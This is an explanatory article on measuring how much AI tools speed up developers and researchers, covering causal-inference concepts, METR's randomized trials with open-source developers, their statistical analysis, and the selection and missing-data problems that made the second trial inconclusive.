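# Measuring how much AI speeds up individual developers and researchers

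## What does it mean to say that AI speeds a person up?

Software developers and researchers now do much of their work with AI tools, and a small field of study tries to measure how much difference the tools make, usually called *uplift*. Time is the simplest thing to measure. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed from AI.

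If a developer says that AI makes them twice as fast, the claim is true only if the tasks they finished with AI last month would have taken them about twice as many hours without it, at the same standard of work. There is no record of those hours because nobody worked them. The developer can guess, but such guesses can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reported that programmers believed AI had cut their task times by 20% when it had lengthened them by 19%. A manager who looks at output instead has to decide what to count. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, identifies 187 markers of productivity and related outcomes, while a typical study uses only five. Some of the obvious markers are poor ones, because AI can raise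 the number of lines of code by writing wordier code, and developers can raise the number of finished changes by splitting one change into three.

How much AI speeds people up matters most when those people are building AI. If AI makes its own developers faster, they may produce better AI sooner, which makes them faster again, so progress could compound. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the possible end of that trend as a system that designs and develops its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet". It also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but there is no direct way to convert the amount of code into hours saved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development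 AI itself performs. The question is hard to answer even with inside access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations.

### The missing counterfactual

When a developer does a task on a given occasion, the effect of AI is the difference between two potential outcomes: the time the task takes with AI and the time it takes without. An observer can only ever see one of them, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the fundamental problem of causal inference. The outcome that isn't observed is called the *counterfactual*.

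Having a developer do the same task twice, once with AI and once without, measures the speedup only if two conditions described by Holland hold. The result must not depend on when the measurement happens, and the first run must not affect the second. A light switch meets both conditions well enough that flicking it off and on is a decent experiment. Programming fails the second condition because someone who has already fixed a bug knows where it is. Giving the same task to two similar developers instead requires assuming that both would have taken equally long under equal conditions, which is hard to believe of any two programmers.

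Researchers can estimate the average speedup over many tasks, even though they can't measure it for any single task. For each task, they flip a coin to decide whether the developer may use AI. With enough tasks, the two groups have roughly the same mix of easy and hard work, and of times when the developer is alert or tired, because the coin flip doesn't depend on any of these. The average time for tasks without AI is then an estimate of how long the tasks in the other group would have taken, on average, without it.

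The coin is needed because people would otherwise choose which tasks to do with AI. Suppose a developer uses AI for small jobs that take an hour either way, and works by hand on hard jobs that take two hours either way. AI doesn't speed this person up, yet their timesheet shows AI tasks taking half as long. Holland calls such a raw difference the "prima facie" effect. It equals the true average effect if the assignment to AI or no AI is independent of how long the tasks would take in each condition. Randomization is meant to ensure that independence.

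A randomized trial usually assigns whether a developer is allowed to use AI. Developers who are allowed to use it may still choose not to, so the trial measures the effect of having access.

### One task, one person, a group

"The effect of AI" can refer to three levels:

- The effect on one task is the comparison between its two potential times. Nobody can observe it.
- The individual effect is one person's average effect over the tasks that person does. A researcher can estimate it, at least in principle, if the person does many tasks in both conditions.
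- The average effect is the average over all the people and tasks in a study. Trials estimate this one best.

An average can hide a lot. In the invented group below, four developers each have work that would take ten hours without AI.

| Developer | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | −50% | 2.00 |
| Ben | 10 | 8 | −20% | 1.25 |
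| Chloe | 10 | 12 | +20% | 0.83 |
| Dan | 10 | 15 | +50% | 0.67 |
| All four | 40 | 40 | 0% | 1.00 |

A trial that estimated the average perfectly would show that AI has an average effect of zero. Yet Ana would be right when she says it makes her twice as fast, and Dan would do better to switch the tool off. The average is useful to a company that must buy licences for all four or for none, but it is almost useless to Ana. Holland writes that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the person of interest, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

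Statisticians call effects that differ between people or tasks *heterogeneous*. Effects can also vary within one person's work. Chloe's +20%, for example, might combine gains on writing tests with heavy losses on debugging. A partial check is to split the group and estimate the average effect in each part. If the true averages differ, the effect isn't constant. If they match, the effect may still vary between people, since pairing Ana with Dan and Ben with Chloe gives an average of exactly zero for both pairs.

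### Percentages, factors and logarithms

Becker and colleagues define the change in completion time, S, as a ratio of expected times, where "expected" means the long-run average:

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative value means faster work. The speedup factor is the same ratio turned upside down, time without AI divided by time with it, so:

speedup factor = 1 ÷ (1 + S)

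If AI changes completion time by −20%, tasks take 0.80 of their former time, so the speedup factor is 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25. METR's median respondent reported a threefold speedup, which would mean that tasks take a third of their former time, a change of 1 ÷ 3 − 1, or about −67%.

The phrase "20% faster" is ambiguous. It could mean that a task takes 20% less time, which is a speedup factor of 1.25, or that the person works at 20% higher speed, which reduces the time by about 17%. When effects are large, a small difference in the percentage of time saved can be a large difference in the speedup factor. Reducing the time by 90% is a speedup of 10, while reducing it by 95% is a speedup of 20.

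Researchers mostly analyse the logarithm of task time instead of the time itself, for two reasons. First, most tasks are short but a few drag on, and in a plain average one very long task can outweigh all the others in its group. Second, AI probably changes task times by a proportion, not a fixed amount. A tool that halves the work saves five minutes on a ten-minute fix and five hours on a ten-hour feature. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so halving the time counts as −0.69 (in natural logarithms) however long the task is, and doubling it counts as +0.69. These cancel out in an average, whereas −50% and +100% don't.

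The analyst estimates β, the average difference in log time between the two conditions, and converts it to a proportional change in time with S = e^β − 1. A β of −0.69 gives an S of −50%. Becker and colleagues used a regression like this that also adjusts for how long each developer had forecast the task would take, which removes some of the noise that arises when one condition gets more of the hard tasks by chance.

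When effects vary widely, the average depends on how it is calculated. Averaging logarithms gives every proportional change the same weight, while adding up hours gives more weight to the developers who end up spending more of them. For the four invented developers, the average log difference is about −0.08, which converts to about −8%, even though their total hours don't change. Both numbers are correct, but they average different things, and the effects here vary enough to make the gap noticeable.

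### Randomizing people or randomizing tasks

Suppose a researcher studies the same four developers by picking two at random to use AI and comparing them with the other two. There are six possible pairs. If Ana and Ben get AI, they average 6.5 hours against 10 for the others, an apparent change of −35%. If Chloe and Dan get it, the apparent change is +35%. The other four pairs produce −15%, 0%, 0% and +15%. The average over all six is zero, which is correct, but a real study draws only one pair, and its result may be far from the correct answer.

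The *standard error* is the typical size of this scatter. It is the standard deviation of the estimates a researcher would get by running the same study many times, and here it is about 22 percentage points. In practice, researchers can't list all the possible draws, so they estimate the standard error from how much the data vary.

A *95% interval* is usually the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, though this rule needs a larger sample than four people. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An interval from −40% to +5% means that the data are compatible with both a large gain and a slight loss.

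*Power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, where "detects" normally means that the interval excludes zero. A study with 80% power for a change of −20% will miss a real change of that size one time in five. When power is low, finding "no significant effect" is weak evidence that AI does nothing.

Much of the scatter in the example comes from randomizing whole people. Becker and colleagues instead randomized tasks within each person. Each developer listed real tasks from their own software project, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each one. Every developer works in both conditions, so differences in general skill largely drop out of the comparison. This design can also help estimate AI's effect on an individual. If Ana's ten hours consisted of ten identical one-hour tasks, and AI halved the time each took, a handful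 of coin flips would be enough to reveal her −50%. Real tasks differ greatly, so individual estimates are much less certain.

Randomizing tasks has drawbacks too. Participants must agree to do about half of their work without AI. Work in one condition can also affect work in the other, which is a milder form of the bug-fixing problem. For instance, what a developer learns about the code while using AI may help with the next task done without it.

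Randomly assigning each person to a single condition avoids most of that leakage and lets participants reorganize all their work around the tool. However, differences in skill between people then add noise to the estimate. The design also cannot measure the effect on any one person, however long the study runs, because nobody works in both conditions.

A speedup is always relative to some alternative, which a claim like "AI makes me twice as fast" leaves unstated. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two AI models and reduced some of the noise by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further, run faster. They were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to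 reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup factor of 1.8. That factor measures the gain over an older model, since no group worked without AI.

### Speed and value

All of these quantities describe *speed uplift*, which is how much faster a person completes a given set of tasks. *Value uplift* is how much more valuable a person's work as a whole becomes when they are free to change what they work on. Speed uplift depends on which tasks are timed, and METR (2026) separates the tasks a person would have done before AI was available from the ones they choose when they have it. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that value uplift lies between the speed uplifts on those two lists for an idealized worker who divides a fixed amount of time to produce the most value, and whose work doubles in value when they do twice as much of everything. Real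 workers misjudge where AI helps them, so their value uplift can fall outside that range. In METR's survey, the same people who reported a median threefold gain in speed put the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected this gap because people with AI can take on tasks that weren't worth doing when they took more time.

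## What did the first trial with experienced developers find?

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025 with 16 developers. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed that it had saved them time.

Becker and colleagues chose highly skilled developers because few studies had looked at them and earlier work tended to find that AI helps less experienced people most. All 16 contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and generally had high standards for new code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour rather than per task, since paying per task could have tempted them to split up their work or lower their standards.

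### How the trial worked

The tasks included fixing bugs and adding features. Becker and colleagues asked the developers to break large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible, and the completed tasks took two hours on average. Before the coin flip for each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, so the result of the flip could not affect the forecasts.

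With AI allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so METR gave everyone a short training session. With AI disallowed, they could use search engines but not generative AI.

Developers did their tasks in any order they liked and sometimes worked on several at once. They reported how long they actively worked on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. A fair coin could easily produce a split that uneven. One developer completed 28 tasks and another only two, so the result for any single person is much noisier than the average.

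### Why the raw difference is 34% and the adjusted one 19%

The simplest analysis divides the average time with AI allowed by the average time without, which gives 34% more time with AI. Becker and colleagues report 19% as their main result because the coin flips put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the tasks in the other condition. Chance often produces a gap of that size (p = 0.28), but the gap still inflates the raw comparison. Dividing the raw ratio by the ratio of the forecasts roughly corrects for this: 1.34 ÷ (116 ÷ 106) ≈ 1.22, or 22% more time.

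The main analysis makes this correction with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

For each task, T is the time it took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. α sets the baseline, δ measures how steeply actual times rise with forecast times, and ε is the task noise. β is the average difference in log time between tasks with AI allowed and tasks without, given the same forecast. As before, e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage change. The regression result is a little lower than the rough 22%, probably because logarithms give very long tasks less weight.

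A change of +19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. METR (2026) reports a 95% interval of +2% to +39%, which implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the log scale. The interval extends further above 19% than below it because the analysts calculate its ends on the log scale and then convert them to percentages.

Including the forecasts also makes the estimate more precise. Their correlation with actual times was about 0.6, so they separate big jobs from small ones reasonably well, though a lot of variation remains. Even so, the interval only just excludes zero. The data suggest a slowdown, but its size is uncertain and could be only a few percent.

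### What people had expected

| Estimate | Change in time | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The experts had read a detailed description of the study, and METR offered them money for accurate forecasts. They still expected a larger gain than the developers did.

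The developers' two estimates aren't quite comparable. They made the earlier one task by task, while the later one comes from a single exit question about all their work in the trial. Averaging weeks of work from memory is hard, and METR's instructions may have created an expectation by mentioning that participants might like to know whether AI "actually speeds you up". Still, the two estimates were nearly the same, and both were far from the measured result.

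The evidence that developers overestimated AI's help is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if AI made tasks take only 2% longer, the bottom of the interval, the developers' estimate of a 20% reduction in time would still be 22 percentage points too optimistic. METR considered leading its announcement with the overestimate for this reason and because it expected that finding to carry over better to other settings. It put the slowdown in the headline anyway because the slowdown was a real measured effect, and playing it down would have misled people if METR's own researchers were overrating AI.

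The developers seemed better at ranking tasks by how much AI would help than at judging whether it would help at all. AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the biggest savings, and the slowdown was worse on tasks where they expected smaller savings.

### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues had people label what developers were doing in screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds, and kept 74 recordings for analysis. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more. The recordings cannot show how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

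Becker and colleagues listed 20 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown. A revised version of their paper adds one more, the possibility that heavy AI users were less willing to take part. They judged each factor using surveys, interviews, recordings and comparisons between parts of the data. Of the 21, they found evidence for five and evidence against six, and could not decide about the other ten.

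The five likely causes are:

- **Over-optimism.** Developers were free to ignore AI, so someone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Believing that it helped gave them a reason to continue.
- **Familiarity with the work.** The slowdown was larger on tasks where developers rated themselves as experienced. People who already know what to do have less to gain from help.
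- **Large, complex projects.** Developers reported that AI sometimes made unwanted changes in other parts of the code, which they then had to find and remove.
- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI in Cursor generated. More than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** Long-standing contributors know things that nobody has documented, such as why an odd-looking line must stay for the sake of older software.

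A follow-up described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025) supports the points about reliability and unwritten knowledge. METR gave an AI agent a small set of the trial's tasks to do on its own. Its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A developer could therefore receive code that appears to work and still have a lot left to do.

One of the undecided factors would change the meaning of the 19% slowdown. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI. If the extra code did something useful, part of the apparent slowdown was time spent on extra work. However, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16) or to wordier code. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks also slowed down less than the others, while this explanation predicts that they would slow down more.

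Developers may also have accepted working more slowly because AI made the work easier, though this is undecided. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. That tradeoff would make their continued use of AI reasonable, but it wouldn't explain why they thought they were faster.

Becker and colleagues describe this whole analysis as "speculative, suggestive evidence" and warn that the trial lacks the statistical power to compare subgroups. Based on the standard error of the main result, splitting the tasks into two equal groups would give each group's β a standard error of about 0.11, and the difference between the groups one of about 0.16. The difference would have to exceed roughly 0.31 to be statistically significant. The ratio of task time with AI to task time without it would then be at least 1.36 times as high in one group as in the other,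 a bigger contrast than the one between a 19% slowdown and no effect. The comparison by familiarity is even weaker, because METR collected familiarity ratings for only the latter half of the tasks.

Testing many factors also risks false positives, because about one in 20 independent comparisons would look significant by the usual standard even if none of the factors mattered.

### How much depends on the statistical model?

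The regression treats each task's time as a baseline set by the forecast, multiplied by one common AI effect and by random noise. It assumes the noise is unrelated to whether AI was allowed, and the usual standard error calculation also assumes the noise is independent across tasks. A fair objection is that the trial did not guarantee this, since developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI.

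If a developer does the no-AI tasks in the morning while fresh and leaves the AI tasks until late afternoon, the AI tasks will take longer because the developer is tired. The coin flip can't prevent this, because the developer arranges the day after the flip. What a developer learns on one task can also carry over to the next. On this view, the error bars imply more precision than the experiment can deliver, and it would be better to report only the average times and their spread.

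Randomization answers part of the objection, because it lets the regression estimate an average effect even when AI affects people differently. But converting that average from logarithms to a ratio of expected times assumes that the noise behaves the same way in both conditions. The result can be wrong if AI makes task times more variable as well as longer.

The raw ratio of 34% doesn't depend on that assumption, and it also shows a slowdown. Becker and colleagues tried three other regressions, which all gave similar results. One left out the forecasts, one used the forecasts of time with AI instead, and one gave each developer a separate baseline.

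They also checked whether the result depends on how they measured time or on which tasks they included:

| Check | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
| Leave out 25 early tasks that METR randomized by a different method | +20% |
| Keep only developers who used comparable code editors in both conditions | +24% |
| Keep only developers who finished all the tasks they had committed to | +21% |
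| Use the length of screen recordings instead of reported time | +25% |
| Fill in missing review times with extreme values | +14% or +23% |

The recordings cover only some tasks, and reported times for the same tasks show a 24% slowdown, so misreporting doesn't seem to explain the result. Becker and colleagues' last check dealt with 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study. They assumed that the missing work after review would take an hour in one condition and no time in the other, then swapped the two. The slowdown remained in both cases, even though these assumptions were harsh compared with the actual averages of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without.

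Cheating doesn't seem to be a large problem either. Developers used AI in three of the 54 labelled recordings where it was forbidden. They didn't use it in about 16% of the recordings where it was allowed, but the rules didn't require them to.

The width of the interval also depends on the method. Accounting for the grouping of tasks by developer gave similar intervals, while redrawing both developers and tasks at random gave somewhat wider ones. The difference matters because the interval starts at +2%, close to zero, and it matters most to anyone generalizing from these 16 people to other developers like them.

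None of these checks addresses task order. Developers chose the order themselves, so any resulting bias would affect every estimate. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of developers saving their best hours for the no-AI tasks, but they couldn't observe whole working days, and they list task order among the undecided factors. A trial that also randomized the order would largely remove the doubt.

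The bias would have to be fairly large to change the conclusions. If AI really had no effect, the bias would have to lengthen the AI tasks by about 19% relative to the others, which is conceivable. It is hard to believe that the bias was large enough for AI to have saved 20% of the time, as the developers believed, because it would have to lengthen the AI tasks by almost half (1.19 ÷ 0.80 is about 1.49).

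### Earlier trials and later tools

The slowdown surprised people partly because earlier trials had found gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a very basic web server. According to Becker and colleagues, those with an AI assistant took 56% less time. In *How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?* (2024), Paradis and colleagues found a 21% reduction, also on an artificial task. Both teams set the task in advance, so developers couldn't make themselves look faster by redefining the work. But the tasks didn't require years of knowledge of a particular project, and a simple web server probably resembles a lot of the code in AI models' training data.

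*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), by Cui and colleagues, has a setting closer to that of METR's trial. It reports field experiments in which experienced developers did their real work, and those with AI produced 26% more pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for review. Splitting the same work into more pull requests can inflate this measure.

These results don't necessarily contradict METR's. AI could well save time on a small, self-contained exercise but slow developers down in a million lines of code that they know very well. Becker and colleagues suggest something like this, but comparing the trials can't establish it, because they differ in their tasks, participants, AI models and outcome measures, and we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

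*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* reviews 45 papers and concludes that they give no single stable answer on whether AI coding assistants improve productivity in general. Of the 167 productivity results the reviewers classified, 63% were positive, 23% neutral and 10% negative, with the rest mixed. 71% of results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with about 55% of those based on objective measures. This gap fits METR's finding that people overrate AI's help, although the two kinds of result often come from different studies of different things. The reviewers counted only the direction of each result, so a small gain counts as much as a large one.

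The review also finds some signs that junior developers benefit more than senior ones and that gains shrink as tasks get more complex. Both patterns would help explain METR's result, but few studies examine either, and findings for senior developers conflict. The reviewers recommend studying the conditions under which AI helps instead of whether it helps overall.

The AI itself has changed quickly since the trial. METR's developers did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, and METR calls the result a "snapshot" of AI at that time. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant finds it plausible that early-2025 models slowed developers down on "a selected kind of tasks", and worries mainly that people will read more into the result than that. The trial measured how those tools affected 16 experts working on code they knew well, not how much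 today's tools help. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025.

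## Why did the second trial give no clear answer?

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools and more developers. This time tasks took slightly less time with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Many developers had also left out some of the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the data are an unreliable guide to how much current tools help.

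The design was largely the same as before. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. The developers had a median of ten years' experience. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository usually holds the code of one project). METR paid the developers $50 an hour, instead of the $150 it paid in the first trial.

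| Group | Developers | Change in time | 95% interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. They imply standard errors of about 0.14 and 0.06 on the log scale, so the gap between returning and new developers is only about one standard error. Chance often produces a gap of that size, so it is weak evidence that experience with AI helps.

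The change from +19% to −18% is harder to put down to chance, because it is a little over two standard errors if the two trials count as independent. But six of the original 16 developers didn't return, and the pay and the choice of tasks changed along with the tools. METR (2026) calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for how much AI's help has grown since early 2025. A later METR summary says the data suggest "material acceleration", which is a stronger claim than the two intervals alone can support.

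A larger trial would have given narrower intervals but would not have fixed the main problem, which was the error from missing work. Ten times as many tasks would have cut random error to about a third and left that error unchanged.

### Who stayed away, and what they held back

During 2025, many open-source developers began using AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out multi-step programming tasks with little supervision. Participants in the trial must do about half of their submitted tasks without such tools, and a growing share of developers told METR that they wouldn't want to. One developer from the first trial was torn about returning because they "really like using AI".

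If the people who expect the most from AI are also the ones it speeds up most, their absence makes the measured speedup too small. But they could be wrong about how much AI speeds them up, as developers in the first trial were. They might also like AI because it makes work easier rather than faster. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

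Developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. This also makes the measured speedup too small, and does so more directly, since the developer omits tasks because AI seems to help with them.

In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks missing from the trial depends on how many each of these developers held back. If all developers have the same number of tasks and 40% of them hold back a tenth of theirs, 4% of all tasks are missing. If those developers hold back half, 20% are missing. METR believes that the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, but there is no count of the tasks that developers never submitted.

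The first trial had a milder version of the same problem. A participant recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they didn't want to risk being assigned "no AI" on tasks that felt important or daunting. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic an estimate of AI's effect on all the work those developers did in early 2025.

Lower pay probably added to the selection effect, since $50 an hour compensates developers less for giving up a useful tool. METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more. Lower pay may also have deterred busy or well-paid developers for reasons unrelated to AI, and it isn't clear whether AI helps them more or less than it helps others.

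### How much missing work can change the result

Developers hold tasks back before the coin flip, so the comparison among the submitted tasks is still fair, but the result applies only to those tasks. If AI changed the time of every task by the same percentage, any selection of tasks would give the same answer. Selection biases the estimate for developers' work as a whole when AI's effect varies between tasks and the held-back tasks differ from the submitted ones.

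The average effect of AI on the four invented developers described earlier is zero. But if Ana, who works twice as fast with AI, refuses to take part, the trial can measure only the other three. They take 35 hours with AI to do work that takes 30 hours without it, so even a perfect trial would show that AI makes tasks take 17% longer.

In general, the change in time for all the work is a weighted average:

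S(all) = (1 − m) × S(observed) + m × S(missing)

Here m is the missing share of the work, measured in hours without AI. Rearranging gives the bias, which is the missing share times the gap in effects:

S(observed) − S(all) = m × (S(observed) − S(missing))

In Ana's case, the missing share is a quarter and the gap is about 67 percentage points, which gives a bias of 17 points.

If all the work of METR's new developers would take 100 hours without AI, 30 of those hours are missing from the trial, and AI would cut the missing work to a third of its time, then the −4% estimate for these developers understates the speedup. With AI, the 70 observed hours would become about 67 and the 30 missing hours would become 10, for a total of about 77. The true change would be −23%, a speedup factor of 1.30 instead of 1.04. This calculation treats METR's estimate as a change in total hours, which is only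 approximately right because the regression averages logarithms.

The table shows the overall change under other assumptions, keeping the observed change at −4%:

| Effect of AI on the missing work | 10% missing | 30% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 20% longer | −2% | +3% | +8% |
| Takes two thirds of the time | −7% | −13% | −19% |
| Takes a third of the time | −10% | −23% | −35% |
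| Takes a tenth of the time | −13% | −30% | −47% |

The missing share has to be measured in hours because the tasks that people hold back may be unusually long. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each without AI and one that takes 20. If they hold back only the long one, a tenth of the tasks are missing, but more than half of the hours are. If AI cuts the long task to two hours and saves 4% of the time on the others, the true change in total time is −49%, but the trial would measure −4%.

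That −49% depends on counting 20 hours for a task that the developer might never have done by hand. If the developer instead listed what they would have done without AI, the list might not include the long task, and the saving would then be much smaller.

### Tasks that developers didn't finish

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if AI was disallowed by coin flip, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Because this happened after the coin flip, the two groups of finished tasks may no longer be comparable.

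Suppose AI has no effect, and each group has ten tasks. Eight take two hours and two take eight hours, so the average is 3.2 hours in both groups. If developers give up on the two hard tasks when they can't use AI, the average for finished no-AI tasks falls to two hours, and AI appears to make work take 60% longer.

Adjusting for forecasts helps if the developer knew in advance that those tasks would be hard. It doesn't help with tasks that were harder than expected, which are the ones people are likely to abandon. The bias therefore probably makes AI look less useful than it is. AI would look more useful than it is if developers often gave up on tasks where an AI agent had got stuck, since those slow cases would be missing from the AI group.

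### Worst-case and trimming bounds

One response to missing data is to calculate the range of answers it allows. *Worst-case bounds*, which the economist Charles Manski introduced to causal inference, do this by filling in the missing results with the most extreme possible values in each direction. METR did something similar in the first trial when it filled in missing review times, and the range was narrow because only a little time was missing from each task.

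Worst-case bounds assume nothing about why results are missing, but they need a smallest and a largest possible value. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, notes that these bounds often include zero and don't work for outcomes without limits. Task times have no upper limit, so the analyst has to pick one.

Suppose again that 30% of the new developers' work is missing and that the observed change is −4%. If AI did the missing work instantly, the overall change would be −33%. If AI doubled the time for the missing work, the overall change would be +27%, and a larger slowdown is possible in principle. For AI to have halved these developers' total time, at least 48% of the work would have to be missing, however fast AI was at it.

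Unfinished tasks call for a slightly different calculation, because different shares are missing from each group. On the log scale, the width of the worst-case range is:

(missing share with AI + missing share without AI) × log(longest time ÷ shortest time)

METR's trial might have resembled this invented case. Developers finish 95% of tasks when they can use AI and 80% when they can't. The finished tasks take two hours on average (a geometric mean) without AI, and AI appears to cut that by 4%. The unfinished tasks' times are unknown. If every task must take between 15 minutes and 20 hours, AI's effect on the average time for all tasks could be anywhere from a 45% decrease to a 64% increase.

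Lee (2008) developed narrower bounds in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, which studied Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. An evaluation had randomized who could enrol, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job. METR's problem has the same structure because only finished tasks have completion times, and access to AI affects which tasks get finished.

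Lee's *trimming bounds* assume that the treatment affects missingness in only one direction. Here, that means developers would finish with AI any task they would finish without it. The tasks finished with AI are then those that developers would finish either way, plus extra ones they finish only because AI is available. The extra tasks' share of this total is the difference in completion rates divided by the completion rate with AI. In the invented case, this is (95 − 80) ÷ 95, or about 16%.

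Nobody knows which tasks are the extra ones, so the analyst tries both extremes. Removing the slowest 16% of the AI tasks and comparing the rest with the no-AI tasks gives one bound, and removing the fastest 16% gives the other. If the log times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, the bounds are −24% and +21%. These are much narrower than the worst-case bounds but still too wide to show whether AI helps, even before accounting for sampling error.

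Trimming worked much better for Job Corps. Four years after random assignment, more than 40% of people had no job and so no wage. The worst-case bounds on the programme's effect ranged from more than halving wages to more than doubling them. Lee's trimming method ruled out effects below −3.7% or above +11.2%. At week 90 his bounds were 4.2% and 4.3%, even though about 54% of wages were missing. Trimming bounds are narrow when similar shares are missing from both groups, because there is little to trim.

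Lee bounds therefore can't correct for the tasks developers held back. Developers withheld these tasks before random assignment, so they are missing equally from both conditions, and the bounds have nothing to trim however many there are. *Lee Bounds in Practice*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, gives the example of a survey with response rates of 32% and 31%. The bounds would address only the one-point difference, when the bigger worry is the two thirds of people missing from each group.

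The one-direction assumption could also be wrong. An agent might make such a mess of the code that a developer abandons a task they would have finished by hand. In simulations for Development Impact's *Econometrics Sandbox*, trimming bounds failed to include the true effect when treatment made some people drop out and others stay. Even if the assumption holds, the bounds describe only tasks that developers would finish with or without AI, which excludes the tasks that depend most on it.

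### Timing someone who runs several agents

Some developers found it hard to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes on each task writing instructions, the agent works alone for 60 minutes, and the developer spends another 20 minutes checking the result. Each task still takes 100 minutes from start to finish, but the developer works on it for only 40.

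The developer instructs an agent on task A, then another on task B, and has 40 minutes free before the first agent finishes. They check A, then B, and are done two hours after they started. The measured effect depends on what they write down:

| What the developer records | Total for both tasks | Change from 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Start to finish of each task, added together | 200 minutes | 0% |
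| Start of task A to finish of task B | 120 minutes | −40% |
| Active work only | 80 minutes | −60% |

Adding up start-to-finish times counts much of the afternoon twice and hides the whole benefit. Active work is the right measure if the developer does something useful in the free 40 minutes. If they only wait, −40% is a better description. People may also forget to record the moments they spend checking on an agent, and if they fill the gap with a no-AI task from the trial, interruptions from the agents could make that task take longer. Both would make AI look faster than it is. The overall direction of these errors isn't clear.

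METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) avoids the double counting by using records of what METR's staff typed. It counts each ten-minute window in which a person sent at least one message to an AI, but only once even if they had several sessions running. This is still rough, because one short message counts as ten minutes of work, while ten minutes spent reading an agent's code without typing counts as none.

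Differences in quality could also have biased the estimate in either direction. Some developers reported that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If they wrote more tests with AI, some of the recorded time went to extra work, and the speedup on equivalent work was larger than measured. If the code written with AI was worse and somebody had to repair it later, the speedup was smaller than measured.

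Some developers also said that having agents led them to attempt different kinds of task, favouring those AI does well. If so, the time saved on those tasks may overstate the gain in value. METR judged the problems with timing, quality, unfinished tasks and changes in task type to be less severe than those caused by the selection of people and tasks.

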